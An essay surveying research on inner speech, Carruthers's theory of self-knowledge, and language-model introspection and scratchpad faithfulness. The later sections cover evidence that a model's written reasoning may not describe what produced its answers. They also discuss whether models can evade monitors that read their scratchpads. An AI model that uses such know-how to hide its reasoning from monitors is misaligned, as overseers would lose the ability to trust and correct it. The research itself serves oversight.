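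To find out whether language matters earlier in life, researchers have to study people who grew up with little of it. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after schools for them opened in the late 1970s. Pyers and Senghas (2009) found that the first generation of signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing. They also did worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, although the test used pictures and needed little language. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the test.

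This fits the idea that people partly learn to think about beliefs by talking about them. But conversation gives people information about others' minds as well as new words, and the signers may have benefited mainly from the information. In either case, the man in Varley and Siegal's study could have learned to understand false beliefs through language before his stroke.

### The language network and the rest of the brain

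*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) makes the most ambitious case against a large role for language in thought. Its evidence comes partly from people with aphasia and partly from brain scans. In the scans, a network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, becomes active when people understand or produce sentences, whether they are listening, reading or speaking. The network is mostly inactive when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about other people's minds.

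They also argue that language isn't enough for thought, because some people with severe intellectual disabilities speak fluently. And they think languages look designed for communication. For example, common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort without making speech much harder to understand.

Other experiments support their claim about logic. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) scanned people's brains while they judged logical inferences, which depended on words like "if", "or" and "not", and grammatical inferences, which depended on who did what to whom. The grammatical inferences activated areas that process language, but the logical ones mainly activated other areas. Later, Coetzee and colleagues used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt part of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in grammar. People got worse at the grammatical inferences but not measurably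 worse at the logical ones.

That experiment matters because disrupting an area can show whether people need it, while a scan shows only whether it is active. Together, the experiment and the aphasia cases make it unlikely that adults do logic with the system they use for sentences, although they need that system to read the premises.

Low activity in the language network is good evidence that people aren't building sentences, but weaker evidence that they aren't silently saying words. The network, as Fedorenko and her colleagues define it, doesn't include the areas that plan mouth movements, from which Kunz and colleagues decoded silent words. So a person who silently repeats "four" while carrying it could be using inner speech without much activity in the language network.

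Researchers also don't know exactly what spontaneous inner speech looks like in a scanner. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day, Kühn and Fernyhough (2016) compared words that people said silently on request with inner speech that was already under way when a beeper sounded. Speaking silently on request increased activity in a left frontal speech area and reduced it in an area that processes sound. Spontaneous inner speech increased activity in the sound area and had no significant effect on the frontal one. The study had only five participants and needs repeating, but it suggests that instructed inner speech may not be typical.

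The word "primarily" in the title also leaves open that language is mainly for communication but still useful for thinking. Fedorenko and her colleagues show that several important kinds of thought don't need the language network, but their evidence doesn't rule out that people do some of this thinking better, or more reliably, when they talk themselves through it.

### How often people talk to themselves

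People seem to talk to themselves less often than they would if most thought required inner speech. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) sampled the experience of thirty students with Hurlburt's beeper and found inner speech in about 26% of the samples, slightly more than unsymbolized thinking, and mental images in 34%. Langland-Hassan and colleagues cite an average of 20% for inner speech.

The students varied widely around the average. Some had no inner speech in any of their samples, while one had it in three quarters. Each student gave only a few samples, so those with none may still have used inner speech at other times, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

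People usually report much more inner speech than this on questionnaires. Hurlburt thinks the questionnaires are wrong. In his experience, many people say confidently that they talk to themselves all the time and then find, when the beeper goes off, that they hardly do. People answering a questionnaire have to describe their experience in general, so they may mainly remember the occasions when their inner voice was most noticeable.

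But Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note that the long interviews used with the beeper may change the experiences people describe. Some questionnaires agree only weakly with one another, perhaps because they ask about different features of inner speech. Nobody has an independent record to check any of these reports against.

Even if researchers knew exactly how often people talk silently to themselves, they would know little about how much reasoning depends on it. The beeps in these studies come while people are eating breakfast or waiting for buses, as well as while they are solving problems. Someone who talks silently for a quarter of her day might do so during nearly all of her difficult decisions, or mostly about songs and old arguments. To measure how much reasoning depends on inner speech, researchers would need to compare reports from beeps during reasoning with reports from other times,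 and then test whether people reason worse without the words.

### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan tested whether people who report little inner speech are worse at tasks that seem to need it. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, they recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little. The two groups were similar in age, sex and education.

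Participants tried to remember lists of five words in order, judged whether the names of two pictures rhymed, and alternated between adding and subtracting three. They also decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. The groups differed on the first two tasks:

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
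| Words that sound alike, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, correct | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling, correct | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternating sums without reminders, correct | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Average time for each of those sums | 2.68 seconds | 2.71 seconds |

The differences in memory and rhyming are real but modest. For recall, the standardised effect was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31). People who report little inner speech can still remember words and judge rhymes. They also did much better at silent rhyming than the people with aphasia, though the tests weren't identical.

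The differences in memory and rhyming disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud during the tasks. This suggests that saying the words helps, and that saying them aloud works about as well as saying them silently. But the participants chose whether to talk, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning people to speak or stay quiet would be a better test.

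The result for alternating sums is surprising, since interference experiments suggest that people use silent words as reminders for this task. Nedergaard and Lupyan think that people with little inner speech may have found other ways to keep track. The two results are compatible. Someone who normally relies on silent reminders will have trouble if they are suddenly taken away, but someone who has never relied on them has had years to develop an alternative, such as picturing the sign or counting on their fingers.

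However, the study was too small to rule out a minor difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings.

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that their study is an original contribution but argues that it doesn't show that anyone lacks inner speech completely. This criticism seems right. Many people in the low inner speech group reported having some, as Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge, so the study compared people with more inner speech to people with less. Fernyhough cites Lind's commentary to support his own doubts about whether current methods could identify people with no inner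 speech.

One of the study's results adds to the doubt. People find it harder to remember a list of words that sound alike, such as "bought", "caught" and "taut", because they confuse the sounds in memory. If the low group weren't using sounds, similar words should have caused them less trouble. But their recall fell by about 0.7 words and the high group's by about 0.8, which was not a significant difference. The test was weak, but the result is consistent with the low group silently rehearsing the words and noticing it less. Nedergaard and Lupyan say that their measurements can't distinguish between having less inner speech and being less aware of it.

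### Where words seem to matter most

Reasoning about exact numbers is the best candidate for reasoning that needs words, or something like them. The Pirahã, a people in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that Pirahã speakers could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes once it was hidden. Their answers were close to the right number, as if they were estimating.

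Frank and colleagues (2012) then gave similar tasks to English speakers who were repeating speech. These speakers also began to estimate, and made the same kinds of mistakes. A non-verbal task that was equally difficult for each person didn't have this effect, so distraction alone doesn't explain it. Repeating speech interfered most while people were taking in the quantity, presumably because they couldn't count.

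Growing up among people who count doesn't make up for lacking number words. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a shared sign language and communicated with their own gestures. They used money and lived in a society that uses numbers, but they couldn't consistently match sets of more than three objects exactly. Their difficulty suggests that people need to learn a counting system to think about larger numbers precisely.

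People can also calculate with symbols other than silent words. Some move the beads of an imaginary abacus, and the people with aphasia whom Varley tested could use written numerals. But ordinary adults seem to keep some of their arithmetic in words. After Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999) taught Russian–English bilinguals new sums in one language, the bilinguals were slower to give exact answers in the other, but not slower to estimate. So people may need learned symbols for exact arithmetic, and inner speech is the most common way of using them.

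Judging silently whether two words rhyme depends more directly on inner speech, since it is hard to see how someone could compare the sounds of the words without calling them to mind. But this is because the task is about sounds, so it gives no reason to think that people need inner speech to draw conclusions.

Outside these cases, inner speech looks more like a useful technique than a requirement. It helps people remember a list, keep their place in a sequence and stick to a plan, but they can often do these things by speaking aloud, writing or looking at a sign instead. Adults can judge short logical arguments, work out causes, recognize that someone holds a false belief and find their way around a room with little or no help from inner speech, although they may have needed language to learn some of these skills.

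Long, open-ended reasoning is harder to assess. Most of these experiments use tasks that take a few minutes and have a right answer, whereas someone deciding whether to leave a job may think about it for weeks and change her mind about which considerations matter. She might rely heavily on inner speech to remember what she concluded yesterday and why, but she might also use feelings, pictures and conversations with friends. Suppressing inner speech for five minutes in a laboratory, by having people repeat the days of the week, won't show how much she relies on each.

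## Carruthers on how people know their own thoughts

Even if a person could make a decision without words, she may learn from inner speech what she has decided. Suppose a woman has been putting off a visit to the dentist. One evening she silently says "I'll go tomorrow" and considers the matter settled. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks she has to work out that she has made a decision, much as a friend would who heard her say the same words aloud, even though she seems to know it straight away.

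If Carruthers is right, people don't simply know what they think. In that case, the contrast with people is no reason to say that a language model finds out about itself in the wrong way when it reads its own scratchpad, which anyone else could also read.

### Why Carruthers changed his mind

In 1996 and 2002, Carruthers argued that some conscious thinking happens in inner speech. On that view, the woman's silent sentence could itself be her decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave this up. Since 2009 he has held that judgements and decisions are always unconscious. On this newer view, the silent sentence is conscious but is only evidence of a decision. He defended the newer view at length in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011).

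*Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Peters, 2013) gives Carruthers's main reason for denying that a sentence of inner speech is a decision. A decision settles what someone will do and leads directly to action, which a sentence of inner speech can't do on its own. If a smoker silently says "I'll stop smoking", the words will change his behaviour only if he understands them, takes them to apply to him and has decided to do what they say. An actor learning a part could say the same words and then light a cigarette. Carruthers concludes that the unconscious attitudes behind the sentence produce the action.

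But decisions depend on other attitudes too. A decision to see the dentist gets the woman to the surgery only if she knows where it is, yet it is still a decision. Frankish could say that someone who habitually keeps her resolutions decides to go by telling herself that she will. Carruthers would reply that her unconscious commitment to keeping resolutions settles the matter. His account of self-knowledge could survive some exceptions, because even if saying the sentence sometimes makes the decision, the woman still has to recognise that she was deciding and not just hoping.

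### One faculty for everyone's thoughts

People work out what others think from what they say and do, which psychologists call mindreading. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers argues that a single mental faculty does this and also gives people all their knowledge of their own beliefs, decisions and other attitudes. According to his interpretive sensory-access theory, the faculty receives only sensory information, including inner speech and mental pictures, and always has to interpret it, whether the attitudes are the person's own or someone else's.

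Carruthers accepts that people know their own sensations, mental images and some feelings without interpreting anything. In his view, a woman with a toothache can know directly that her tooth hurts and that the words "I'll go tomorrow" went through her mind, but not that she has decided to go.

Carruthers calls a process "interpretive" if it uses information about the person's circumstances, behaviour or recent mental life, according to the definition Alex Byrne quotes in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Such a process can be fast, unconscious and reliable. As Byrne points out, the theory allows that people may know their own minds much better than they know other people's. But it rules out infallibility, because some of the information they rely on will be wrong.

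In rough terms, the theory is that the woman unconsciously decides to see the dentist, and this sets off speech production. Her brain plans the sentence "I'll go tomorrow" without moving her mouth. It also predicts how the sentence would sound, and she experiences the prediction as a silent voice. Because she is paying attention to the voice, global broadcast carries the sound to many systems in her mind. Her language system works out what the words mean, as it would if a friend had said them.

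The mindreading faculty then has to infer which attitude the sentence expresses. "I'll go tomorrow" could be a decision, a prediction, a promise or a joke. Given that her tooth hurts and she has just been looking up the surgery's opening hours, the faculty interprets the sentence as a decision, and she comes to believe that she has decided to go to the dentist tomorrow. The decision itself was never broadcast, so her belief about it rests entirely on the sentence and its context.

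The last step could also go wrong. She may have said the sentence because it relieved her guilt, without having decided anything. A friend who has heard her say it on the last four evenings might interpret it better than she does. Gilbert Ryle, who held a similar view in 1949, thought some things are easier to find out about other people than about oneself. Carruthers agrees that more evidence doesn't always make people more accurate.

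### Why it doesn't feel like interpretation

Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente object to theories of this kind because sentences are often ambiguous. If someone silently says "Jane's cup is full", the words leave open whether Jane owns the cup or is only using it, and whether it is full of tea or coins, but the speaker has no doubt about what she means.

Carruthers can accept that the words leave this open, since he thinks the mindreading faculty interprets them in context. But he needs to explain why people hardly ever notice themselves doing this with their own speech. When a friend says something odd, they sometimes stop and wonder what he meant. Carruthers suggests that the mindreading faculty works with two simple rules:

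A person thinks she is in a certain mental state → she is in that state.

A person thinks she is not in a certain mental state → she is not in that state.

These rules are useful shortcuts for understanding others, because people are usually right about their own attitudes. When a person's faculty applies the rules to her, they imply that she can't be wrong about her own attitudes. The faculty therefore accepts its first interpretation of her inner speech without looking for another, and she has no sign that she is interpreting.

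This would explain why self-knowledge seems direct even if it isn't. However, Carruthers infers the rules from what would make a mindreading faculty efficient, not from experiments that detect them. Byrne adds that the rules mainly explain why people think they can't be wrong about their own minds. That belief is stronger than the belief that they can know their thoughts without background information, which most people have probably never considered.

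### People who are wrong about their own minds

Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people confabulate, meaning they sincerely give a false account of their own thoughts or reasons. One involved a patient called Joe, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. Michael Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" so that only the right half received it. Joe got up and left the van where he was being tested. When Gazzaniga asked him why, he immediately said he was going to the house to get a Coke.

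The left half of the brain usually controls speech, and Joe's left half hadn't received the instruction. Anyone who believes that people have direct access to their own intentions would expect that access to fail here. Carruthers uses the case only to argue that, since Joe had no idea he was making up his intention, other people's confidence that they know their intentions directly may also be poor evidence that they do.

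People with intact brains make similar mistakes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The stockings were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had made any difference.

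In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the switches, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wasn't wearing any.

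These results don't test knowledge of a current judgement very directly. The shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen a pair of stockings, not about which pair they preferred. The people with the photographs were wrong about what they had chosen, but they may have forgotten the face or trusted the photograph over their memory. According to Peters, Carruthers uses this experiment mainly to argue that people often don't know which feature of something they are responding to.

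### Writing against one's own opinion

Carruthers gets better evidence from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. In a typical study, students who strongly oppose higher tuition fees write in favour of them. The researchers lead some students to think they have little choice and others to think they are writing freely, for example by having the second group sign a statement saying so. Afterwards, all the students answer a questionnaire about fees.

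The students who think they wrote freely report less opposition to higher fees than before, and sometimes support them. This shift is often large, and it happens even on subjects people consider important. The other students don't change their answers, although their essays are usually just as persuasive.

Freely choosing to write the essay makes people feel bad, and they feel better once they have given an answer that fits what they wrote. They can also feel better in other ways. For example, if researchers first ask how important fees are, students say that fees don't matter much, and then report as much opposition to higher fees as before. People seem to use whichever way of feeling better the researchers offer first.

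Carruthers thinks the students' mindreading faculties interpret them as having freely done something bad. When they see the question, they silently try out possible answers and choose the one that feels best. That answer makes their essay look less bad, so their guilt fades. But their belief about fees hasn't changed. If they had direct access to it, they would know their answer was a lie, which ought to make them feel worse.

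It is hard to show that the students haven't really changed their minds. The question might make them think about fees again, and guilt might lead them to a milder judgement. Their answer would then accurately report what they had just come to think. Carruthers says that there is no plausible way for a question to produce a new belief in these circumstances, but questions often make people reconsider. The order of the questions doesn't rule this out, because students who have already relieved their guilt by calling the subject unimportant have no further reason to soften their opinion.

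The essay experiments are therefore the most relevant evidence for Carruthers, but they aren't decisive, because the students may have changed their minds. To rule that out, researchers would need a way to tell what students believe when they answer without relying on their answer.

### Whether mistakes show that access is never direct

Even if the students are wrong about their own beliefs, people might know other thoughts of theirs directly. Philosophers such as Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman think that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have direct access to their thoughts. If so, we should expect mistakes when people interpret themselves.

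Carruthers replies that these philosophers need to say when people use each method, and that nobody has done so in a way that fits the evidence. Many mistakes involve ordinary thoughts that people had good reason to pay attention to. He also thinks one faculty is a simpler explanation than two methods.

His demand is fair, but it can be partly answered. People may have direct access to what they are judging or deciding now, but have to guess what caused it and what they thought earlier. This would explain Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers and probably the people with the photographs. It would explain the students' essays only if the students had changed their minds. Simplicity is also a weak reason to prefer one faculty while it is still uncertain whether people have any direct access.

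In a comment published with Carruthers's essay, another philosopher points out that frequent mistakes don't make self-knowledge as unreliable as knowledge of other minds. The philosopher also questions how interpretation could start. A person's silent remark that "fees should not rise" is evidence of her belief only if she usually believes what she silently says. She could learn this by comparing her inner speech with her beliefs, but to do that she would already need another way to know her beliefs.

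Carruthers doesn't have to accept that people learn the connection in this way. The mindreading faculty might have a built-in tendency to treat sincere statements as expressions of belief, and that tendency might be reliable even if nobody has checked it, just as people can learn by looking without first checking their eyesight against another sense. Anyone who thinks that knowing something requires being able to give a reason for it will find this less satisfying.

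### Two problems from neurology

Peters is sympathetic to Carruthers but doubts his use of one experiment. Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) asked people to lift either index finger when they heard a click. The click came from a magnet that stimulated the motor cortex on one side of the brain, which made people more likely to lift the finger on the opposite side. Carruthers says the participants claimed to have been aware of deciding to lift that finger. Peters points out that the original paper reports no such claims, only that 80% of the participants were not aware of any effect on their responses.

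The stimulation might also have produced a real urge to move the finger. In an earlier experiment by Fried and colleagues (1991), electrodes in a nearby brain area made patients want to move a particular part of the body. Stronger stimulation then made that part move. If something similar happened with the magnet, people who said they had wanted to lift the finger would have been right.

Peters's other problem comes from two rare disorders. In anarchic hand syndrome, a hand does complicated things its owner doesn't intend. One woman's left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and later grabbed her brother's ice cream, to her dismay. People with utilization behaviour also perform inappropriate actions, such as brushing their teeth at a doctor's appointment because somebody put a toothbrush in front of them. But they don't find this strange, and they say the action had to be done.

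If people learn their intentions only by interpreting their behaviour, Carruthers needs to explain why patients react so differently to similar actions. He could say that mindreading works normally in people with anarchic hand syndrome but not in people with utilization behaviour. Some evidence suggests that the second group has trouble with mindreading. But one patient was troubled by his anarchic left hand and not by the utilization behaviour in his right hand. Peters argues that, on this explanation, the man's mindreading faculty would have to be both working and broken.

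The case is hard for Carruthers to explain, but it involves only one patient. The patient's mindreading faculty could be working but receiving different information about each hand. Peters finds this implausible as a general explanation because of the evidence that utilization behaviour impairs mindreading, but it may still be true of this man. A test of how well he understood other people's intentions would help decide between the two explanations.

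### Knowing without eavesdropping

Byrne agrees with Carruthers that people have no inner sense that detects their thoughts, but thinks inner speech is a more reliable guide to those thoughts than Carruthers allows. He proposes this rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "If the inner voice speaks about *x*, believe that you are thinking about *x*." When the woman hears "I'll go tomorrow", she can conclude that she is thinking about going to the dentist. She will almost always be right, and she doesn't need to consider her recent behaviour. The rule works only for one's own thoughts, since nobody can hear another person's inner voice. This explains why self-knowledge seems special even though it involves an inference.

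But the woman can use the rule to learn only what she is thinking about, not whether she has decided to go. Carruthers thinks the second kind of knowledge requires interpretation, so the rule and his view could both be right.

Byrne has a separate rule for belief: if something is the case, believe that you believe it. To find out whether she believes that whales are mammals, a person asks herself whether whales are mammals and, if the answer is yes, concludes that she believes it. Anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief about herself, even if she is wrong about whales. The inference still looks odd, because facts about whales are not evidence about her.

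Carruthers replies with a dilemma. If her answer is a silent sentence, such as "Whales are mammals", she is expressing her belief and has to interpret what she said. If it is an unconscious judgement, the system that follows the rule must be able to detect that judgement, which would require an inner sense after all.

In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Byrne chooses the second option and denies that it requires an inner sense. Someone who hears a kettle whistling can conclude from this that the water is boiling, without needing to know that she believes the kettle is whistling. Similarly, she can start from the premise that whales are mammals and conclude that she believes it, without first detecting a judgement. This seems to answer the dilemma, but it leaves open whether people actually reason this way, particularly in the experiments where their answers about themselves are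 wrong.

Johannes Roessler thinks that people know what they are thinking in much the same way they know what they are doing, because thinking is also something they do. Someone making tea doesn't have to watch her hands to find out what she is doing, and Roessler rejects the idea that people learn about their thoughts by listening to themselves. Dorit Bar-On and Jordan Ochs likewise argue that a person is in a special position to express her own thoughts, and that Byrne's rule misses this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bar-On and Ochs don't develop a detailed alternative.

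These views fit the experience of talking to oneself better than the idea that people overhear an inner voice. Carruthers would say that they describe how self-knowledge appears to people but leave out the processes that produce it. He argues that his opponents can't set those processes aside as subpersonal, because they claim that people know their own thoughts in a different way from other people's. If the same faculty produces both kinds of knowledge, that claim is false. Still, someone can know that she is silently saying "I'll go tomorrow" because she is doing it, and then have to interpret whether she meant it.

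### Whether people know before they speak

The theory also offers an answer to an old puzzle about talking to oneself. If the woman already knows that she will go tomorrow, she learns nothing by saying it, but if she doesn't know, it is hard to see how she could intend to tell herself. Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, describes two common solutions. Carruthers and others deny that she already knows, and hold that the sentence gives her evidence about what she thinks. Bart Geurts denies that she is trying to inform herself, and thinks that people use inner speech to strengthen commitments, as they do when making a promise.

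Jorba thinks there is a third possibility. The woman might first have a definite conscious thought without words, of the kind Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, and then put it into words. She would know the thought beforehand but know it differently afterwards, much as people can feel an emotion and still learn something by naming it. Jorba also allows that some unsymbolized thoughts never become words and that some thoughts exist only once the person has said them.

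This view is more flexible than Carruthers's, but neither requires people to have inner speech whenever they know what they think, because his theory also counts mental images and behaviour as evidence. The disagreement is over whether anyone has conscious thoughts without words or images. Carruthers doubts the reports of such thoughts, but if even some of them are accurate, people have a kind of access to their thoughts that his theory excludes.

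### A model reading its own scratchpad

If Carruthers is right, having to read its own thoughts doesn't by itself stop a language model from knowing them. A model that writes "so the total must be 408" and later reports that it concluded this may be relying on the text. A woman who learns from a sentence in her inner speech that she has decided to see the dentist is also relying on words. On this theory, the privacy of inner speech gives people more evidence about themselves but not a different kind of knowledge, so it doesn't matter that other people can read the model's scratchpad.

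Carruthers's theory also assumes that there is an attitude behind the sentence for the person to discover. If a model has nothing resembling a belief or decision, it can't discover one by reading its scratchpad. The model's interpretation must also be right, and a scratchpad can misdescribe the computation that led to the answer. Carruthers removes one objection to self-knowledge in models, but he doesn't show that they have it.

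Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, of Google DeepMind, had a similar view of human self-knowledge in mind when they wrote *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They propose that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. The report doesn't have to be immediate, and the model doesn't have to be conscious.

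Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had pictured the animals on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it couldn't have read anything aloud. They conclude that it was most likely imitating how people describe writing poems, so its description doesn't count as introspection.

They then asked an earlier model, Gemini Pro 1.0, about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. The program divides each token's score by the temperature, *T*, before applying the softmax rule:

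*P*(token) = *e*^(score of that token ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of *e*^(score ÷ *T*) over all tokens

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. At 1.5, it is only about twice as likely, so the model makes surprising choices more often. The model has no direct access to this setting, and when Comșa and Shanahan simply asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one.

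The model did better when Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants first and then judge its own temperature from the sentence. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". It wasn't always right, and they didn't measure how often it was. They argue that the successful reports are a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They add that the same reasoning could take place in a scratchpad that users don't see.

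### Whose temperature is it?

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that this isn't introspection. She compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary. However convincing the diary is, the character doesn't exist and so can't have the thoughts it describes. Introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who lasts from the thought to the report. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she notes that a company may process successive steps of a conversation in different data centres, with little to connect them except the text. She thinks a record of a conversation can't provide the psychological continuity that makes somebody the same person over time.

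Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this objection. They point out that any model could continue another model's conversation as if it had been there from the start, so they asked for the elephant sentence and the estimate in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. This reduces the problem, but the model still produces a response one token at a time.

It is also unclear how much continuity introspection needs. A man with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes and still know what he is thinking now. Zakharova acknowledges that some people will accept a subject that lasts only a moment, so she gives a second argument that doesn't depend on the first.

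When a person feels hungry, she can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is hers or someone else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Gemini's estimate lacks this immunity, because Gemini could have judged another model's sentence about elephants in the same way. Zakharova compares Gemini to a person who reads a muddled paragraph and concludes that its author was anxious. The conclusion may be right, but she would use the same method whether or not she wrote the paragraph.

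Zakharova suggested testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that models were no better at predicting their own temperature than other models' temperature, and that asking for factual or crazy text could change their answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and argue that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection in models.

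Carruthers's theory answers only part of Zakharova's argument. If he is right, people also interpret evidence about themselves, so interpretation can't be what makes the model's report defective. But a person's inner speech can't come from anyone else. The woman may be wrong about whether "I'll go tomorrow" expresses a decision, but it can't express her friend's decision. Some people with schizophrenia believe that other people's thoughts are in their minds. As Zakharova notes, this is the opposite mistake, because they disown their own thoughts rather than claim someone else's.

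A scratchpad doesn't offer the same guarantee. A developer can insert a sentence into it, and the model will continue as if it had written the sentence itself. The hidden states depend only on the model's weights and the text, so they will be the same whoever wrote the words. The model may detect a sentence that is unlike anything it would normally write, but if the wording is typical, it cannot tell that someone else wrote it. People are in a similar position in choice blindness experiments. When the experimenter swaps the photographs, people explain a choice they didn't make, because they infer their reasons from evidence that no longer reflects their own choice.

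Zakharova's third argument is that the minimal account is too broad, because it also covers many systems that monitor themselves but plainly don't introspect. A printer's low-ink warning, for example, accurately describes an internal state that causes the warning. Carruthers's theory would exclude the printer, because a printer can't interpret anyone's thoughts. A language model is harder to exclude, because it can often work out what a person means from what they have written, and it can do the same with its own scratchpad.

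## What experiments show about models' visible reasoning

A girl who has done a sum in her head may still have to write out the working for her teacher. If she writes down the steps she took, her working is accurate, but she would have given the same answer without it. The boy beside her copies the answer and then invents working that leads to it. The teacher can't tell from the two pages which working was invented.

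Like the teacher, people who read a model's scratchpad need to keep two questions apart. One is whether the answer depends on the text, so that the model would have answered differently if the text had been different or missing. The other is whether the text is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the answer. The girl's working is faithful, although her answer doesn't depend on it. The rows of dots that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's models wrote in 2024 are the opposite case, because the models' answers depended on them but the dots didn't describe anything.

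In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a scratchpad faithful if its steps affect the answer, the answer results from that reasoning, and the text mentions every important cause. They also list logical soundness, but accept that a model could reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately. Most experiments test only part of this definition, and what their results show depends on which part they test.

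### Whether the answer depends on the text

The obvious way to test whether a model's answer depends on its scratchpad is to damage the scratchpad and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, and the answer often stayed the same. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrote that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 is 144, and it still answered 12 after the researchers deleted that step.

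If a model gives the same answer after a step is removed from its scratchpad, it may still have used that step the first time. A model may be able to find the square root of 144 by remembering it, calculating it or matching it to a similar problem, and if one method fails, it may use another. If the answer does change, the cause may only be the unusual text, since a scratchpad with a missing step is unlike anything the model would normally write.

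*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that how much a model's answer depends on its scratchpad varies with the task. If the model could answer a question immediately, the scratchpad may only justify an answer that it already favours. If the task is too hard for that, the model has to use its intermediate steps, so the text helps cause the answer. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan without writing parts of it down will therefore leave evidence for a monitor, a program that reads scratchpads for signs of misbehaviour.

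This is a good reason to trust scratchpads more on hard problems than on easy ones. But a model can depend on its scratchpad even if the words don't mean what they appear to mean. According to Barez and colleagues, models trained on random or corrupted reasoning steps sometimes did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

### Latent thoughts in a chess model

Developers can also give a model room for extra steps without having it write anything. A method called Coconut skips the choice of a token and feeds the hidden state itself back into the model:

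Ordinary scratchpad: next input = numbers that stand for the chosen token

Coconut: next input = *h*, the last hidden state

Researchers use the term "latent thought" for a hidden state that is fed back into the model as input instead of being turned into a word. Choosing a word discards whatever else the hidden state contained, such as a second promising step. Coconut's developers suggested that a latent thought could keep several possible steps open at once, and many researchers have since assumed that latent thoughts work as a private scratchpad.

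Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested this assumption by training a language model with 14 billion adjustable weights to play chess. The model first learned to write an explanation in five sections, on subjects such as king safety and threats, and then choose a move. Further training replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for legal moves and gave larger rewards for better ones. On 100 test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned entirely in words.

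Kshirsagar then interfered with the latent thoughts, both before and after reinforcement learning:

| What the model received in place of its thoughts | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thoughts, unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| The same average thought every time | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing | 44% | 57% |
| Padding of the same length | 39% | 53% |
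| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

(The trained model made 58% legal moves in this run and 61% in the earlier one, which Kshirsagar puts down to small variations in the arithmetic.)

The model made as many legal moves with noise in place of its latent thoughts as with the thoughts themselves. When Kshirsagar repeated the test on the trained model with 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts did a little harm, but replacing them with noise or an average thought still made no clear difference. Replacing them with zeros was disastrous, probably because the model had never received such an input. The thoughts also hardly varied between board positions, with an average similarity of 0.99, where 1 would mean that they all pointed in the same direction. Kshirsagar concludes that the latent thoughts helped mainly during training, by shaping the model's weights, and that the model didn't use them when it moved.

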